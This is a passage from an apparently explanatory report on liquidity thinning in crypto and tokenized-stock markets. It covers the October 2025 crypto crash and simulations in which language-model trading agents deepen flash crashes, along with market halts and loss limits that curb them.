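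These results may be compatible, since the change in speed affected different traders in each case. Rain takes a speed advantage away from the few firms that have one. Xetra's upgrade probably helped market makers update their quotes. On Base, only providers who watched the market constantly could use the faster blocks, and most of the capital in a pool belongs to people who don't watch it that closely.

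### A thinner pool without a spiral

The active provider's profits rose when measured against the price on Binance, a large crypto exchange, ten seconds after each trade, so it was avoiding real losses by leaving when it did. The pool's price also followed Binance's more closely after the upgrade, which suggests the market was still working.

There is also no sign of a feedback loop in which withdrawals lead to more withdrawals. In the model, when a pool has less capital, arbitrageurs have less to gain from it and each remaining provider gets a larger share of the fees. Both effects slow the loss of capital.

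The lost depth did not return during the two months the study covers. The gap between the 10% and 19% estimates suggests that the pool kept thinning after the first month. Depth moved to a new normal level, so there isn't really a recovery time to measure.

Coinbase probably lost the most money, because blockchain fees from arbitrage in this pool fell from $5,700 a day to $900. Arbitrageurs' daily profits after fees rose from $4,500 to $6,300, although the higher price of ether inflates the later figures. Ordinary traders paid a few cents more. According to the model, passive liquidity providers were most at risk, but nobody has measured what happened to them.

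### Why this now matters for shares

On 17 September 2026 the SEC allowed trading of US shares in pools like these. Its order covers tokenized stocks, which are blockchain tokens that carry the same rights as the ordinary share, including votes and dividends. As WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026) explains, the order frees qualifying venues from registering as exchanges for five years, and frees certain firms that put their own capital into the pools from registering as dealers. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026) lists the main conditions:

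- The pool's program must run on a public blockchain, although the venue decides who may trade.
- The number of stocks and the trading in each must stay within set limits.
- Trading must stop whenever the main exchange halts the share.
- The venue may not lend participants money to buy tokens.

The ban on lending removes one source of the forced selling described earlier, at least within the venue. The trading halts are also stricter than anything that applied to the pools on Base. But none of these conditions concerns the time between blocks, so each venue runs at the speed of its blockchain, and the blockchain's operator may change that speed for reasons unrelated to shares.

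Within three weeks, the crypto exchange OKX and the parent company of the New York Stock Exchange had filed to open a venue where more than 60 stocks would trade around the clock (Grigera Naón, *NYSE owner and crypto exchange OKX seek SEC clearance*, 2026). The venue would use pools built on Uniswap v4, the successor to the software behind the pools that Jia and Yu studied (Prior, *OKX And NYSE Parent ICE Build Tokenized Securities Venue*, 2026). Base already carries 120 of Coinbase's stock tokens for eligible users outside the United States (EconoTimes, *Coinbase Expands Tokenized Stocks on Base to 120 Listings*, 2026).

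A pool for shares is appealing partly because long-term holders could deposit what they own and earn fees without watching the market. In the model, these holders are passive providers. An AI agent that manages such a deposit and thinks for a minute before acting would also be a passive provider, however good its judgement, because 300 blocks can pass in that minute.

Shares may behave differently from ether. Ether trades at all hours, so arbitrageurs always have an outside price to compare with. When a share token trades on a Sunday, there is no current price from the main exchange. Weekend news could then move the price sharply on Monday morning, exposing every passive provider's capital at once. But ordinary investors may make up a larger proportion of traders, which by Menkveld and Zoican's reasoning would make speed less harmful. The SEC's order requires venues to publish data on trades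 and pools soon after each trade, so researchers should be able to repeat the comparison on shares the next time a blockchain changes its speed.

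## The crypto market crash of 10 October 2025

Futures exchanges, which handle most crypto trading, automatically sell a customer's position once losses have nearly used up the collateral. The pool on Base that thinned in the summer of 2025 did not itself force anyone to sell. On Friday 10 October 2025, the exchanges sold billions of dollars' worth of customers' positions within 40 minutes, while the buy orders near the current price almost disappeared.

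The US government's announcement of a 100% tariff on Chinese imports triggered the crash. *The Great De-Leveraging*, by Ved, puts the announcement at 20:50 UTC. Regular trading in US shares had ended 50 minutes earlier, so people reacted mainly in crypto markets, which never close. Amberdata's *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds* dates the announcement to 14:57, which leaves a six-hour delay before the crash to explain. That earlier time seems to refer to President Trump's first warning, which Ved places at around 15:00.

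Bitcoin had traded at around $122,000 that day and reached its low at about 21:20. Published lows range from $107,000 to under $105,000, probably because exchanges' prices drifted apart and data firms average different sets of them. Amberdata's figures for the 14 hours to 03:00 show that most other coins fell much further:

| Coin | Largest fall | Fall remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 14.9% | 6.8% |
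| Ether | 20.1% | 11.6% |
| Solana | 33.0% | 14.9% |
| XRP | 51.3% | 13.5% |
| Dogecoin | 64.7% | 20.5% |
| Uniswap | 70.1% | 26.9% |

### How an exchange closes a losing position

The main product on these exchanges is the perpetual future, a contract that follows a coin's price and never expires. Regular payments between traders betting on a rise and those betting on a fall keep its price close to the coin's. Some exchanges let customers hold positions worth up to 125 times their collateral, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share-index futures at CME (Chitra, *Autodeleveraging*, 2025).

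A customer who deposits $1,000 and buys $10,000 of contracts loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10%. Before that point, at a fall of 9%, for example, the exchange's program takes over the position and sells it with a market order. If the sale averages 9.5% below the original price, $50 of the deposit remains and may go into an insurance fund. If the order book is thin and the sale averages 12% below, the loss is $1,200 and somebody has to cover the $200 beyond the deposit.

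The insurance fund pays first. If it can't cover the shortfall, the exchange turns to automatic deleveraging, which closes profitable positions on the other side of the market against the losing ones so that the winners' gains cover the rest. On exchanges that handle over 95% of the trading, customers with the highest profit multiplied by leverage lose their positions first.

Whether one liquidation leads to another depends heavily on market depth. Suppose bad news has lowered a coin's price from $100 to $95, and customers A, B and C each hold contracts on 1,000 coins. The exchange liquidates A at $95, B at $93 and C at $91, and each customer's collateral runs out $1 below their liquidation price. Buyers are waiting for 1,000 coins per dollar of price in a normal book, but only 200 in the thin book.

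| | Normal book | A fifth of the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Price after the sale of A's position | $94 | $90 |
| Next accounts to reach their thresholds | none | B and C |
| Final price | $94 | $80 |
| Collateral left over or missing | $500 left over | $13,500 missing |

A's sale is the same size in both cases. In the normal book, the price stops $1 above B's threshold. In the thin book, it falls past both remaining thresholds, and the exchange sells B's contracts for an average of $87.50, which is $4.50 below the price at which B's collateral ran out. The example assumes that no new buyers arrive in the meantime.

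### How much the exchanges sold, and how thin the books became

Nobody knows the total value of the forced liquidations. Ved counts just over $5 billion that day, Amberdata $9.9 billion over 14 hours on nine exchanges, and Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* more than $19 billion. The counts cover different exchanges and periods. Exchanges also limit how many liquidations they report per second, so the Financial Stability Institute treats $19 billion as a lower bound, according to Proof of Talk. Outsiders can't reconcile the figures, partly because Binance, the largest exchange, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) points out.

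The estimates agree better on timing. In Amberdata's data, 70% of the liquidations happened between 20:50 and 21:30, including $3.2 billion in one minute at 21:15. About 84% of the total came from customers who had bet on rising prices.

Amberdata also added up the bitcoin futures orders waiting within 0.5% of the current price on seven exchanges. There were $104 million at the start and an average of $37 million during those 40 minutes. Buy orders reached a low of $170,000 at 21:27, a fall of 99.7%. Spreads widened on every exchange, though by very different amounts (in basis points, with the first column including the crash):

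| Exchange | Average over 14 hours | Average from 20:50 to 21:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Binance | 0.22 | 2.50 |
| OKX | 0.36 | 2.69 |
| Bybit | 0.47 | 1.84 |
| Hyperliquid | 0.50 | 3.33 |
| Deribit | 3.67 | 12.05 |

Other estimates of the lost depth are lower. A CoinDesk report copied by cryptonewz (2025) puts the loss at more than 80% across major exchanges, and Amberdata's *The liquidity that vanished* gives 46% for orders within 0.1% of the price, probably averaged over a longer period. Kaiko's *When October Surprise Meets Crypto Liquidity Drought* (2025) describes bitcoin order books on several exchanges that looked empty for several minutes.

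*Binance pays $283 million in compensation* (The Block, 2025) reports that the coin ATOM briefly traded below one cent on Binance, then recovered to about $3.50. Binance attributed the fall to market sell orders reaching limit orders that customers had left in the book, some since 2019. Sell orders reached one-cent stub quotes in a similar way in 2010.

### How deleveraging breaks a hedge

Deleveraging keeps an exchange solvent and keeps some forced sales out of the order book, but some of the profitable positions it closes are market makers' hedges.

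Suppose a market maker owns 1,000 coins and has sold futures on 1,000 coins to protect itself. If the price falls from $100 to $90, the market maker loses $10,000 on the coins and gains $10,000 on the futures. On the futures exchange, the futures position looks like a very profitable bet, so the exchange may close it. The market maker keeps most of the gain but now owns 1,000 unhedged coins, and a further fall to $80 would cost it $10,000. In the thin book above, selling new futures to restore the hedge would lower the price by another $5. The market maker could also sell the coins, or hold them and hope for a recovery, but it has little reason to buy more.

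According to altFINS's *Summary* of a CryptoSlate article, this happened to market makers on 10 October and led many to withdraw. The account is plausible, but the timing suggests that deleveraging did not start the withdrawal. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) shows that deleveraging on Hyperliquid, a large exchange that runs on a public blockchain, was concentrated between 21:16 and 21:21. Liquidity there had already become much more dependent on a few providers by 21:00. The broken hedges may instead help to explain why bitcoin order books were emptiest after 21:21.

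Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid closed about $2.1 billion of positions to cover a shortfall of roughly $100 million and took $45–52 million more of the winners' profits than it needed. Chitra also shows that closing winners' positions by rank can eliminate one winner's entire position and leave a nearly identical one untouched. Taking the same proportion from every winner would be fairer, and a market maker would lose part of its hedge rather than possibly all of it.

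### Documented withdrawal and disputed blame

Market makers clearly pulled back. Forced selling uses up only buy orders, yet sell orders close to the price also fell by an average of 63% during the 40 minutes. As the price dropped, the old sell orders stayed at higher prices, and market makers did not post enough new ones near the current price.

Their motives are less certain. The CoinDesk report says that risk systems restricted their trading, and Kaiko thinks it highly likely that volatility made them less willing to trade. They also had reason to fear better-informed traders. One Hyperliquid account finished building a $400 million bet against bitcoin a minute before the tariff announcement, although Galaxy found no proof that its owner knew about the announcement in advance.

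The writer Molly White reports that critics, including the tracking platform Coinwatch, accused market makers of worsening the crash by leaving. Galaxy, which has a financial interest in both Binance and Hyperliquid, replies that nobody owes anyone a "fair" bid. None of the published figures identify which firms cancelled their orders on Binance or other conventional exchanges, so they can't show whether any firms coordinated.

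A commentator quoted in The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* said that market makers could not move their inventory because Binance's trading connections, deposits and withdrawals were failing. Binance said in a statement republished by Deep News (2025) that its order matching and trading connections had worked normally, but it admitted to brief technical failures. AMBCrypto reports that transfers between customers' accounts on Binance were impaired from 21:18 to 21:51. Some customers therefore could not add collateral in time.

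The chief executive of OKX, a rival of Binance, blamed the crash on "irresponsible marketing campaigns", according to CoinGecko's history of the dispute. He was referring to Binance's promotion of USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, which many customers used as collateral. USDe fell to about $0.65 on Binance but stayed near $0.99 on the decentralized exchange Curve. Binance valued the token at the price on its own market, so customers who had pledged it faced liquidation.

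Binance replied that prices had reached their low at 21:20–21:21, before the severe fall in USDe began at 21:36. In January 2026 it added that about 75% of liquidations had happened before its price indexes went wrong, according to cryptonewz (2026). Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the accusations "far-fetched" in Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). The timing supports Binance's position that the pricing problem did not start the crash, but by its own figure about a quarter of the liquidations happened during or after that problem.

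### Equal depth from 100 providers or from two

An order book can look deep and still depend on very few firms. Sepper (2026), in *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)*, compares two books that each hold $1 million of buy orders. One has 100 market makers with $10,000 each, and the other has two with $500,000 each. A seller gets the same price in both. If one market maker leaves, the first book loses 1% of its depth and the second loses half.

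Sepper's measure estimates how badly forced sales would go on a given exchange. For each coin it takes a large sale, such as 10% of all open positions, works down the waiting buy orders and calculates how far the average price would be below the current one. This gap is the slippage. The exchange's slippage-at-risk is the level that 95% of its coins stay at or below. Sepper then raises the slippage of coins that rely on few providers, using the effective number of providers,

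*N* = 1/(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …),

where each *w* is one provider's share of the depth. This gives 100 for the first book and 2 for the second.

On Hyperliquid, the average effective number across coins fell from 8.7 at 18:00 on 10 October to 2.8 at 21:00, then rose to 6.9 by midnight. At 21:00, 134 of 184 coins had an effective number below three.

Sepper argues that the measure gives early warning. Between 08:00 on 9 October and 08:00 on 10 October, depth on Hyperliquid fell by a third and slippage-at-risk rose from 2.4% to 3.1%. But the data cover only 26 days and one major crash, and Sepper treats the reading at 20:00 as both a warning of the crash and part of it. The measure also implied an insurance fund of $313 million, which seemed to match a shortfall of $305 million until Chitra revised the shortfall to about $100 million. The effective number also can't show whether 100 firms have the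 same risk limits and might all leave together.

### Large orders that everyone can see

On Hyperliquid, a trader can have the exchange split a large order into small trades at regular intervals. The order's direction, size and duration become public before the first trade. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) compares 465,000 of these announced orders with 4.3 million large orders that traders split without announcing them.

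The announced orders moved the price by about 10 basis points less while they traded, and their lasting effect was about 5 basis points smaller. The order book tilted towards the side that had to absorb them, other traders traded less in the same direction, and there was little sign that anyone traded ahead of them. Traders choose whether to announce, and those with private information have a reason not to, so some of the difference may reflect what they knew. But traders who used both methods also had a smaller lasting effect when they announced, so differences between types of trader don't fully explain the result.

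Forced sales ought to benefit in the same way, because the exchange sells when collateral runs low, not because it has news. Hyperliquid even makes customers' positions public. Yet on 10 October there were too few buyers. Lack of time is a likely reason, since a liquidation can arrive all at once and a buyer can't know how many more will follow. Spreading out forced sales would give buyers time to respond, but it would also expose the exchange to further price falls. Barone and Lillo's results don't show which effect would be larger in a crash.

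### How strongly did the selling feed on itself?

Amberdata describes the crash as a loop in which liquidations lowered prices and caused more liquidations. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) estimates the loop's strength on Hyperliquid from a public log of every forced trade. It multiplies the price move caused by a dollar of forced selling by the additional forced selling caused by such a move. The result, which corresponds to *f* in the loss spiral, rose from 0.03 the day before to about 0.2 between 20:50 and 21:20. At 0.2, total selling is 1.25 times the initial amount, so the loop was far from sustaining itself.

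One reason is that Hyperliquid's backstop directly absorbed 63% of the forced selling after 20:50, so that selling never reached the order book. In the worst minute, the exchange force-sold $641 million of positions, but only $64 million went through the book. The mechanism that may have driven market makers away therefore also weakened the loop.

But a loop can also run between exchanges. If liquidations on Binance lower the price on Hyperliquid and cause liquidations there, Garcia Seuma's estimate treats the price fall as an outside shock. A second estimate in the same paper is similar, but it counts all forced selling through the order book in the first half-hour as the initial shock, so it misses any chain reaction in that period. There was a loop, but its strength across the whole market is unknown.

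The price reversals suggest that the failure was worst in smaller coins. Bitcoin regained just over half of its fall that night, and the tariff news could justify some of the remaining loss. Dogecoin fell by 65% but ended only 21% down, a much larger reversal than liquidity providers normally earn for holding inventory.

Spreads recovered within hours, but depth took much longer. Bitcoin orders within 1% of the price fell from about $8 million before the crash to $3 million at the low, and were still near $6 million the following April, according to Kaiko data summarized by Whale Alert (2026). By October 2026, bitcoin and ether books were deeper than on the day of the crash, while those of smaller coins were thinner, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (2026). Binance helped the recovery by offering market makers $100 million in cheap loans.

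Customers who had borrowed bore much of the cost, and some 1.6 million accounts faced liquidation. Binance's insurance fund paid about $188 million, according to insights4vc's *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*. Binance also paid $283 million to customers who had lost money because of the collateral problem. Bloomberg's figure of about $600 million in compensation is larger because it includes offers to businesses. Hyperliquid's liquidity vault, which takes over losing positions, reportedly earned more than $40 million, according to The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*.

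### No closing time and no common halt

In 2010 a five-second pause on one exchange stopped all trading in the E-mini. The crypto exchanges had no shared rule for pausing trading. Some smaller exchanges went offline for minutes, but when only one exchange stops, its customers can't close their positions there while prices keep moving elsewhere. In 2026 Binance introduced a price limit that applies only to its own spot market. The Defiant's *Binance introduces spot price guardrails in post crash overhaul* compares the limit to a circuit breaker.

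Regulated markets also usually separate the exchange from the clearing house, which manages collateral and defaults. Crypto platforms often perform both roles, as Reverre points out in comparing the two systems. When a clearing house runs short, its member firms share the loss, usually through a process that people oversee. But on a crypto exchange, a program can close a customer's hedge within seconds.

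Regular trading in US shares did not resume until Monday, which left shareholders exposed to the news all weekend. The delay also gave potential buyers more than two days to decide what they would pay, while buyers on the crypto exchanges had about half an hour before prices reached their lowest point.

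## Hundreds of language-model agents in a simulated market

Records of the October 2025 crypto crash can't show how much of the fall came from thin order books, because nobody can rerun the crash with books that stay deep. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) makes that comparison in a simulation of a stock owned by hundreds of AI trading agents. It runs the same crash twice, once with order books that thin and once with thinning switched off. With 400 agents, a crash became almost twice as deep, and thinning accounted for about half of the increase.

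### How three language models traded

Wang and Saxena first measured how three language models trade: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received a description of recent prices and an account with 300 shares, then decided whether to buy, sell or hold and how many shares to trade. The descriptions varied the price change over the last five minutes (nine values from −6% to +6%) and whether the shares had just been bought or were 3% below their purchase price. Half of the descriptions included a headline saying that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered nine times for every combination, three times for each of three stocks.

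The false headline matters here only as a shock that reaches many agents at once. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw it, and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. Wang and Saxena also tested DeepSeek and Luna with other bad news, such as the chief executive's resignation, which had much the same effect.

Without a headline, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold after large falls if its position was already losing money, doing so in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6%. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired its shares, but sold in up to a third of cases once its position was down 3%.

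These frequencies became the simulated agents' rules, so an agent in a given situation sells as often as the model did. Because nine answers per situation is a small sample, Wang and Saxena redrew the answers at random, and the main crash result of 17.3% mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. They also had Luna make the decisions directly for ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as under the fixed rules.

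### A share whose buyers never leave

The simulated share is always worth $100 and trades for one hour in steps of one second. Each second,

price change = *λ* × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise,

where *λ* is the price impact of one share. It starts at $0.0004 and rises up to fivefold with the volatility of the past minute, which is how the model represents thinning. The simulation has no order book and no liquidity provider that could cancel an order. Instead, value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100, and sell in the same way when it is above.

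After ten minutes, one of three shocks hits the market: the headline, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes. With no agents in the market, these lower the price by 0.1%, 2.6% and 9.2% respectively. The largest shock is meant to resemble the crash of 6 May 2010.

The size of that crash can be calculated from the rates of selling and buying. Selling 220,000 shares over 300 seconds means selling 733 a second. The price falls until value traders buy 733 a second, which they do when it is 733/80 = $9.17 below value. Price impact affects only how fast the price falls. The price covers about two thirds of that distance in 31 seconds normally, or in 6 seconds with full thinning. The sale lasts five minutes, so the price has time to fall the full amount in either case.

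The simulations confirm that the size of the crash from a steady sale in this market depends on how much others are willing to buy. Without agents, the price still fell 9.2% when Wang and Saxena switched thinning off or doubled the price impact, but it fell 18.4% when they halved the demand from value traders.

### What the agents add

Each agent manages 300 shares for one investor and decides every 240 seconds, at a different moment from most of the others. Wang and Saxena got this interval by timing TradingAgents, a popular open-source system in which several language-model analysts confer before trading. An agent that decides to sell places one order for its whole position.

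In the largest shock, 200 agents following DeepSeek's rules deepened the fall from 9.2% to 13.8%. With 400 agents the fall was 17.3%, and with 800 it was 23.7%. Agents following Gemini's rules deepened it much less, to 10.8% with 400 agents, because they did some buying as prices fell. Luna's agents had no effect because they ignored prices.

Agents that decided faster made the crash worse. A rough calculation explains why. The 400 agents own 120,000 shares between them. If they all sell within one decision cycle while the outside sale is still running, a shorter cycle means that more shares reach the value traders each second:

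| Time between decisions | Agents' sales per second | Fall at which value traders buy everything on offer | Fall in the simulation (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 500 | 15.4% | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 1,000 | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| 60 seconds | 2,000 | 34.2% | 35.9% |

The estimate overstates the number of sellers by assuming that every agent sells, but it also ignores thinning, so its errors partly cancel out. Still, it shows that the faster agents sold to the same buyers in less time, and did not need to hold more shares or misread the market more often.

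This left the agents' owners worse off. With 240-second decisions, the 400 agents sold 66% of their shares at prices at least 5% below value, and their owners ended 6.9% behind someone who had kept their shares. The value traders bought at these low prices and gained when the price recovered.

### How much of the damage comes from thinning

Wang and Saxena call any fall of at least 5% below value a flash crash. These are their results for DeepSeek agents with and without thinning:

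| | With thinning | Without thinning |
|---|---|---|
| Headline, 200 agents: runs with a flash crash | 93% | 0% |
| Headline, 400 agents: runs with a flash crash | 100% | 100% |
| Sale of 120,000 shares, 400 agents: average fall | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Sale of 220,000 shares, 400 agents: average fall | 17.3% | 13.4% |

In the last row, the price falls 9.2% without agents, whether or not there is thinning. The agents add 8.1 percentage points to that fall with thinning and 4.2 without it, so thinning accounts for about half of their effect. Thinning matters more when agents are present because they sell in lumps. An order for 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents in calm conditions and by 60 cents with full thinning. If several orders arrive within a few seconds, the price drops before the value traders have bought much. A deeper drop also puts more agents in the situations where DeepSeek tends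 to sell.

The results for the headline depend on the same two things. The headline reaches 14 out of 15 agents, or about 187 of 200. If all 187 sell over 240 seconds, they sell an average of 233 shares a second, which value traders would absorb at about $2.90 below value. The price passes the 5% threshold only when orders bunch together in a thin market. With 400 agents, the average rate is 467 shares a second, which value traders absorb only at $5.80 below value, so the average rate alone is enough to cause a flash crash.

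So thinning liquidity matters most when there are few enough agents that the market can almost absorb their sales. A larger population can sell enough to crash the market even if liquidity doesn't thin.

### Spreading out the sales

Real agents don't share a decision cycle. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds, 400 agents caused a flash crash after the headline in 13% of runs, down from 100%. With 600 agents, the market still crashed in 97% of runs.

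Splitting orders also helped. With 200 agents, a headline crash occurred in 13–17% of runs when each agent sold in two equal parts over one cycle, and in none when each sold in four. But 400 agents still crashed the market every time. In the 220,000-share sale, four-part orders reduced the fall with 400 agents from 17.3% to 11.2%. That improvement is bigger than the one from removing thinning altogether, and an agent's owner can split orders without anyone's permission.

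Mixing the three models reduced the same fall to 12.8%, mainly because a third of the agents then followed Luna's rules and did not sell on price alone. Assigning the agents different investor personalities, such as a retiree or a day trader, cut headline crashes with 200 DeepSeek agents to 4% of runs. But it also turned some Luna agents into momentum traders, which sold into falling prices and deepened the 220,000-share crash to 12.7%.

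### Halts, loss limits and stop-losses

Wang and Saxena then tested controls that work outside the language model. The table shows the average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Control | Headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt on the agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit that stops trading | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
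| Second source needed for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| The exchange's own pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| *No agents in the market* | *0.1%* | *2.6%* | *9.2%* |

The halt is a simple program that blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within a minute by more than three times its usual variation in calm trading. It acts without waiting for the language model. The halt removed the agents' entire effect on both large sales. The agents' own trades could also trigger it, on average 0.6 times per calm hour for DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for Gemini agents. A looser threshold reduced these false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5 per hour.

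The halt works this well partly because value traders keep buying while it lasts. The automatic pauses in liquidity providers' systems on 6 May 2010 had the opposite effect because they removed buyers. The effect of such a halt depends on what the halted programs would have done next. Agents following DeepSeek's rules would have sold. A halt on Gemini's agents also blocks some purchases, though in these runs the harm from their sales outweighed the benefit of their purchases.

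The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of its full position. In these tests, it also prevented agents from holding more than 300 shares. It prevented all the additional damage in the 220,000-share sale. It helped less in the headline runs, because agents sold before they had lost anything. Of those runs, 6% still ended in a flash crash.

With a conventional stop-loss, which *sells* the position at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs across the three models and three shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. A stop-loss can protect a single investor, but when many investors use the same one, their sales can cause the fall it is meant to protect them from. If all 400 agents sold in the same second, the price would drop by 120,000 × $0.0004 = $48 even without thinning. This is probably too high for a real market,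 where impact tends to grow less than proportionally with the size of the trade. But liquidations on crypto exchanges triggered further liquidations in the same way.

The exchange's pause follows the US Limit Up-Limit Down rule. The price may not move more than 5% from its average over the past five minutes, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. With 200 or 400 agents, the headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. In the 220,000-share sale, the rule paused trading about twice per run and prevented roughly half of the additional fall.

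Stopping an agent could leave its owner stuck with a share that really has lost value. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price a further 9.6–11.1% below the new value, and their owners did worse than those who held. With the halt and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. This supports halting during a temporary overshoot, but they did not test a longer decline, in which selling early would have been better.

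### Two other simulated crashes

*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used language models to choose a remedy for a crash rather than to trade. Shortly before a large sale, the model must either make an indebted trader sell half of its position or place a standing bid that supports the price. The partial sale should work better if the main danger is forced selling, and the bid should work better if it is a thin order book.

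This simulation does have an order book. Its market maker reduces the quantity it offers at each price according to

quantity = normal quantity × max(0.25, 1 − *βσ*/*κ*),

where *σ* measures how far and how suddenly the price has fallen, *β* is the strength of the reaction and *κ* sets the scale. If *β* is 0.5, *κ* is 40 and the normal quantity is 40, then *σ* = 40 leaves 20 units at each price, and *σ* = 60 or more leaves 10. The market maker never cuts more than three quarters and never widens its spread, so it thins the book without withdrawing.

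Lu and colleagues can switch this reaction and the forced selling on separately, and sampled markets with neither, one or both. But in every market the quantity at each price also falls on a schedule, from 400 units to between 24 and 56 at the moment of the shock, so even the markets without the reaction crash with a thin book. The published results compare how well the models chose, but don't show how much each mechanism deepened the fall.

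Luna, the one model with complete results in the main study, chose the better remedy in 30 of 48 cases from a description alone, and in 37 when it could first run experiments on a copy of the market. Its average loss compared with the best choice fell from 8.9 units to 3.8. The stakes were small, since this reduction is equivalent to a price 0.01% higher for two or three of the simulation's 96 steps. Some of the benefit may have come from general information about crashes. When Luna received results from an unrelated market, its loss was 6.5, and the difference from 3.8 could be due to chance.

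The third simulation comes closest to withdrawal as defined here. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) models trading in bitcoin perpetual futures using data on 66 sharp falls between 2020 and 2024. A small language model, Mistral-7B, suggests in advance how four types of trader might behave but does not trade itself. Each simulated market maker has its own volatility threshold and cancels all its quotes once volatility exceeds it.

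Each of the 500 runs had 100 traders. When the language model suggested values for the traders' behaviour, the price crashed (fell by at least 1.93% within a second) in 17.6% of runs. It crashed in 15.2% when the values were taken by hand from earlier research, and in only 0.8% when they were drawn at random from a broad range. The language model's suggestions were thus about as good as existing estimates.

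Pham and colleagues also calculate that less "leverage amplification" would reduce the crash rate from 17.6% to 13.6%. This is weaker evidence about borrowing than it sounds, because their leverage measure combines the speed and acceleration of the price with its volatility and contains no information about debt. The reduction also comes from a statistical model fitted to the 500 runs, not from new runs with less leverage. They limit their causal claims to the simulator. They did not run the market with withdrawal switched off, so how much withdrawal contributes to crashes remains unknown.

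### Thinning as an assumption

In all three simulations, liquidity falls under stress because the researchers wrote a rule that makes it fall. The results show what happens when liquidity thins or providers withdraw, but they can't show whether real providers would withdraw. Such rules are common in the field. In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018), market makers stop trading when the price has moved by more than 24 ticks (the smallest possible price changes) in a minute. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* cites a Bank of England model in which the withdrawal of fast traders causes flash crashes.

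The assumed direction is reasonable. Fosset and colleagues found that price trends were linked to weaker liquidity in share-index futures and in all three German bond futures they examined. But the effect of volatility, which causes liquidity to thin in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, ranged from clear in share-index futures to close to zero in futures on two-year German bonds.

The fivefold increase in price impact is harder to justify. It matches the fall in Treasury depth in October 2014, to about a fifth of normal. But in the E-mini in April 2025, the cost of a large trade rose only about 2.6 times, because providers kept refilling the thin book. If real impact rises by less than five times, the agents' addition to the 9.2% crash should lie between the 4.2 points without thinning and the 8.1 with it.

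A more informative simulation would let liquidity providers choose whether to quote. *Robust Market Making* (2025) gives this choice to market makers that learn by trial and error, and reports that being able to withhold a buy quote, a sell quote or both helps them limit their risk. Nobody has yet combined such market makers with a large population of language-model traders.

Wang and Saxena also make a strong assumption in the other direction, that their value traders never run out of money or doubt what the share is worth. In *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II*, a similar pull towards value prevented a crisis even when a whole population of market makers withdrew. Halving the number of value traders in Wang and Saxena's market deepened the 220,000-share crash with 400 agents from 17.3% to 31.6%. If buyers also lost confidence as the price fell, the crash could be even deeper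 and might not reverse.

The agents' information about value also matters. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), language models that replaced random traders moved the price closer to its fair value, because they could identify the gap and traded to close it. Wang and Saxena's models were given recent prices and their own losses, but no estimate of the share's value.

### From a thin share to a deep market

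The figure of 400 agents applies to a share that falls 2.6% when someone sells about $12 million of it over ten minutes, which is typical of a thinly traded stock. Wang and Saxena repeated the main test in markets two, five and ten times as deep, with more agents to match. A market ten times as deep took about ten times as many agents to crash. At 200 agents per unit of depth, the market crashed in 0–24% of runs, and at 300 it crashed in 96–100%. At 200, crashes were rarer in the deeper markets than in the original because many small orders arrive more evenly than a few large ones.

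A crash in the most heavily traded markets would take far more selling. The simulated 2010 crash needs sales of about $4.4 million a minute. Before the pause in the real crash, the mutual fund's program alone sold roughly $150 million of E-mini futures a minute, about 33 times as much. Scaled up by the same factor, a headline crash would take some 10,000 agents with $30,000 each in the same contract, all selling within four minutes. This estimate goes well beyond the depths that Wang and Saxena tested and is only a rough order of magnitude.

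The number of agents also matters less than how much they sell per minute. An agent with 3,000 shares counts as ten of the simulated agents, and one that takes an hour to sell counts for much less than one that sells at once. Depth can also change. It fell in the hours before the 2010 crash, so an estimate based on the morning's order book would have understated the risk by the afternoon.

Far fewer agents can crash a smaller company's stock. In the market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agent accounts that the US broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, though they would all have to own the same stock and react to the same news. Wang and Saxena suggest finding the number for a particular stock by fitting a detailed order-book simulator to its trading records.

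## How alike AI agents trade, and when likeness does harm

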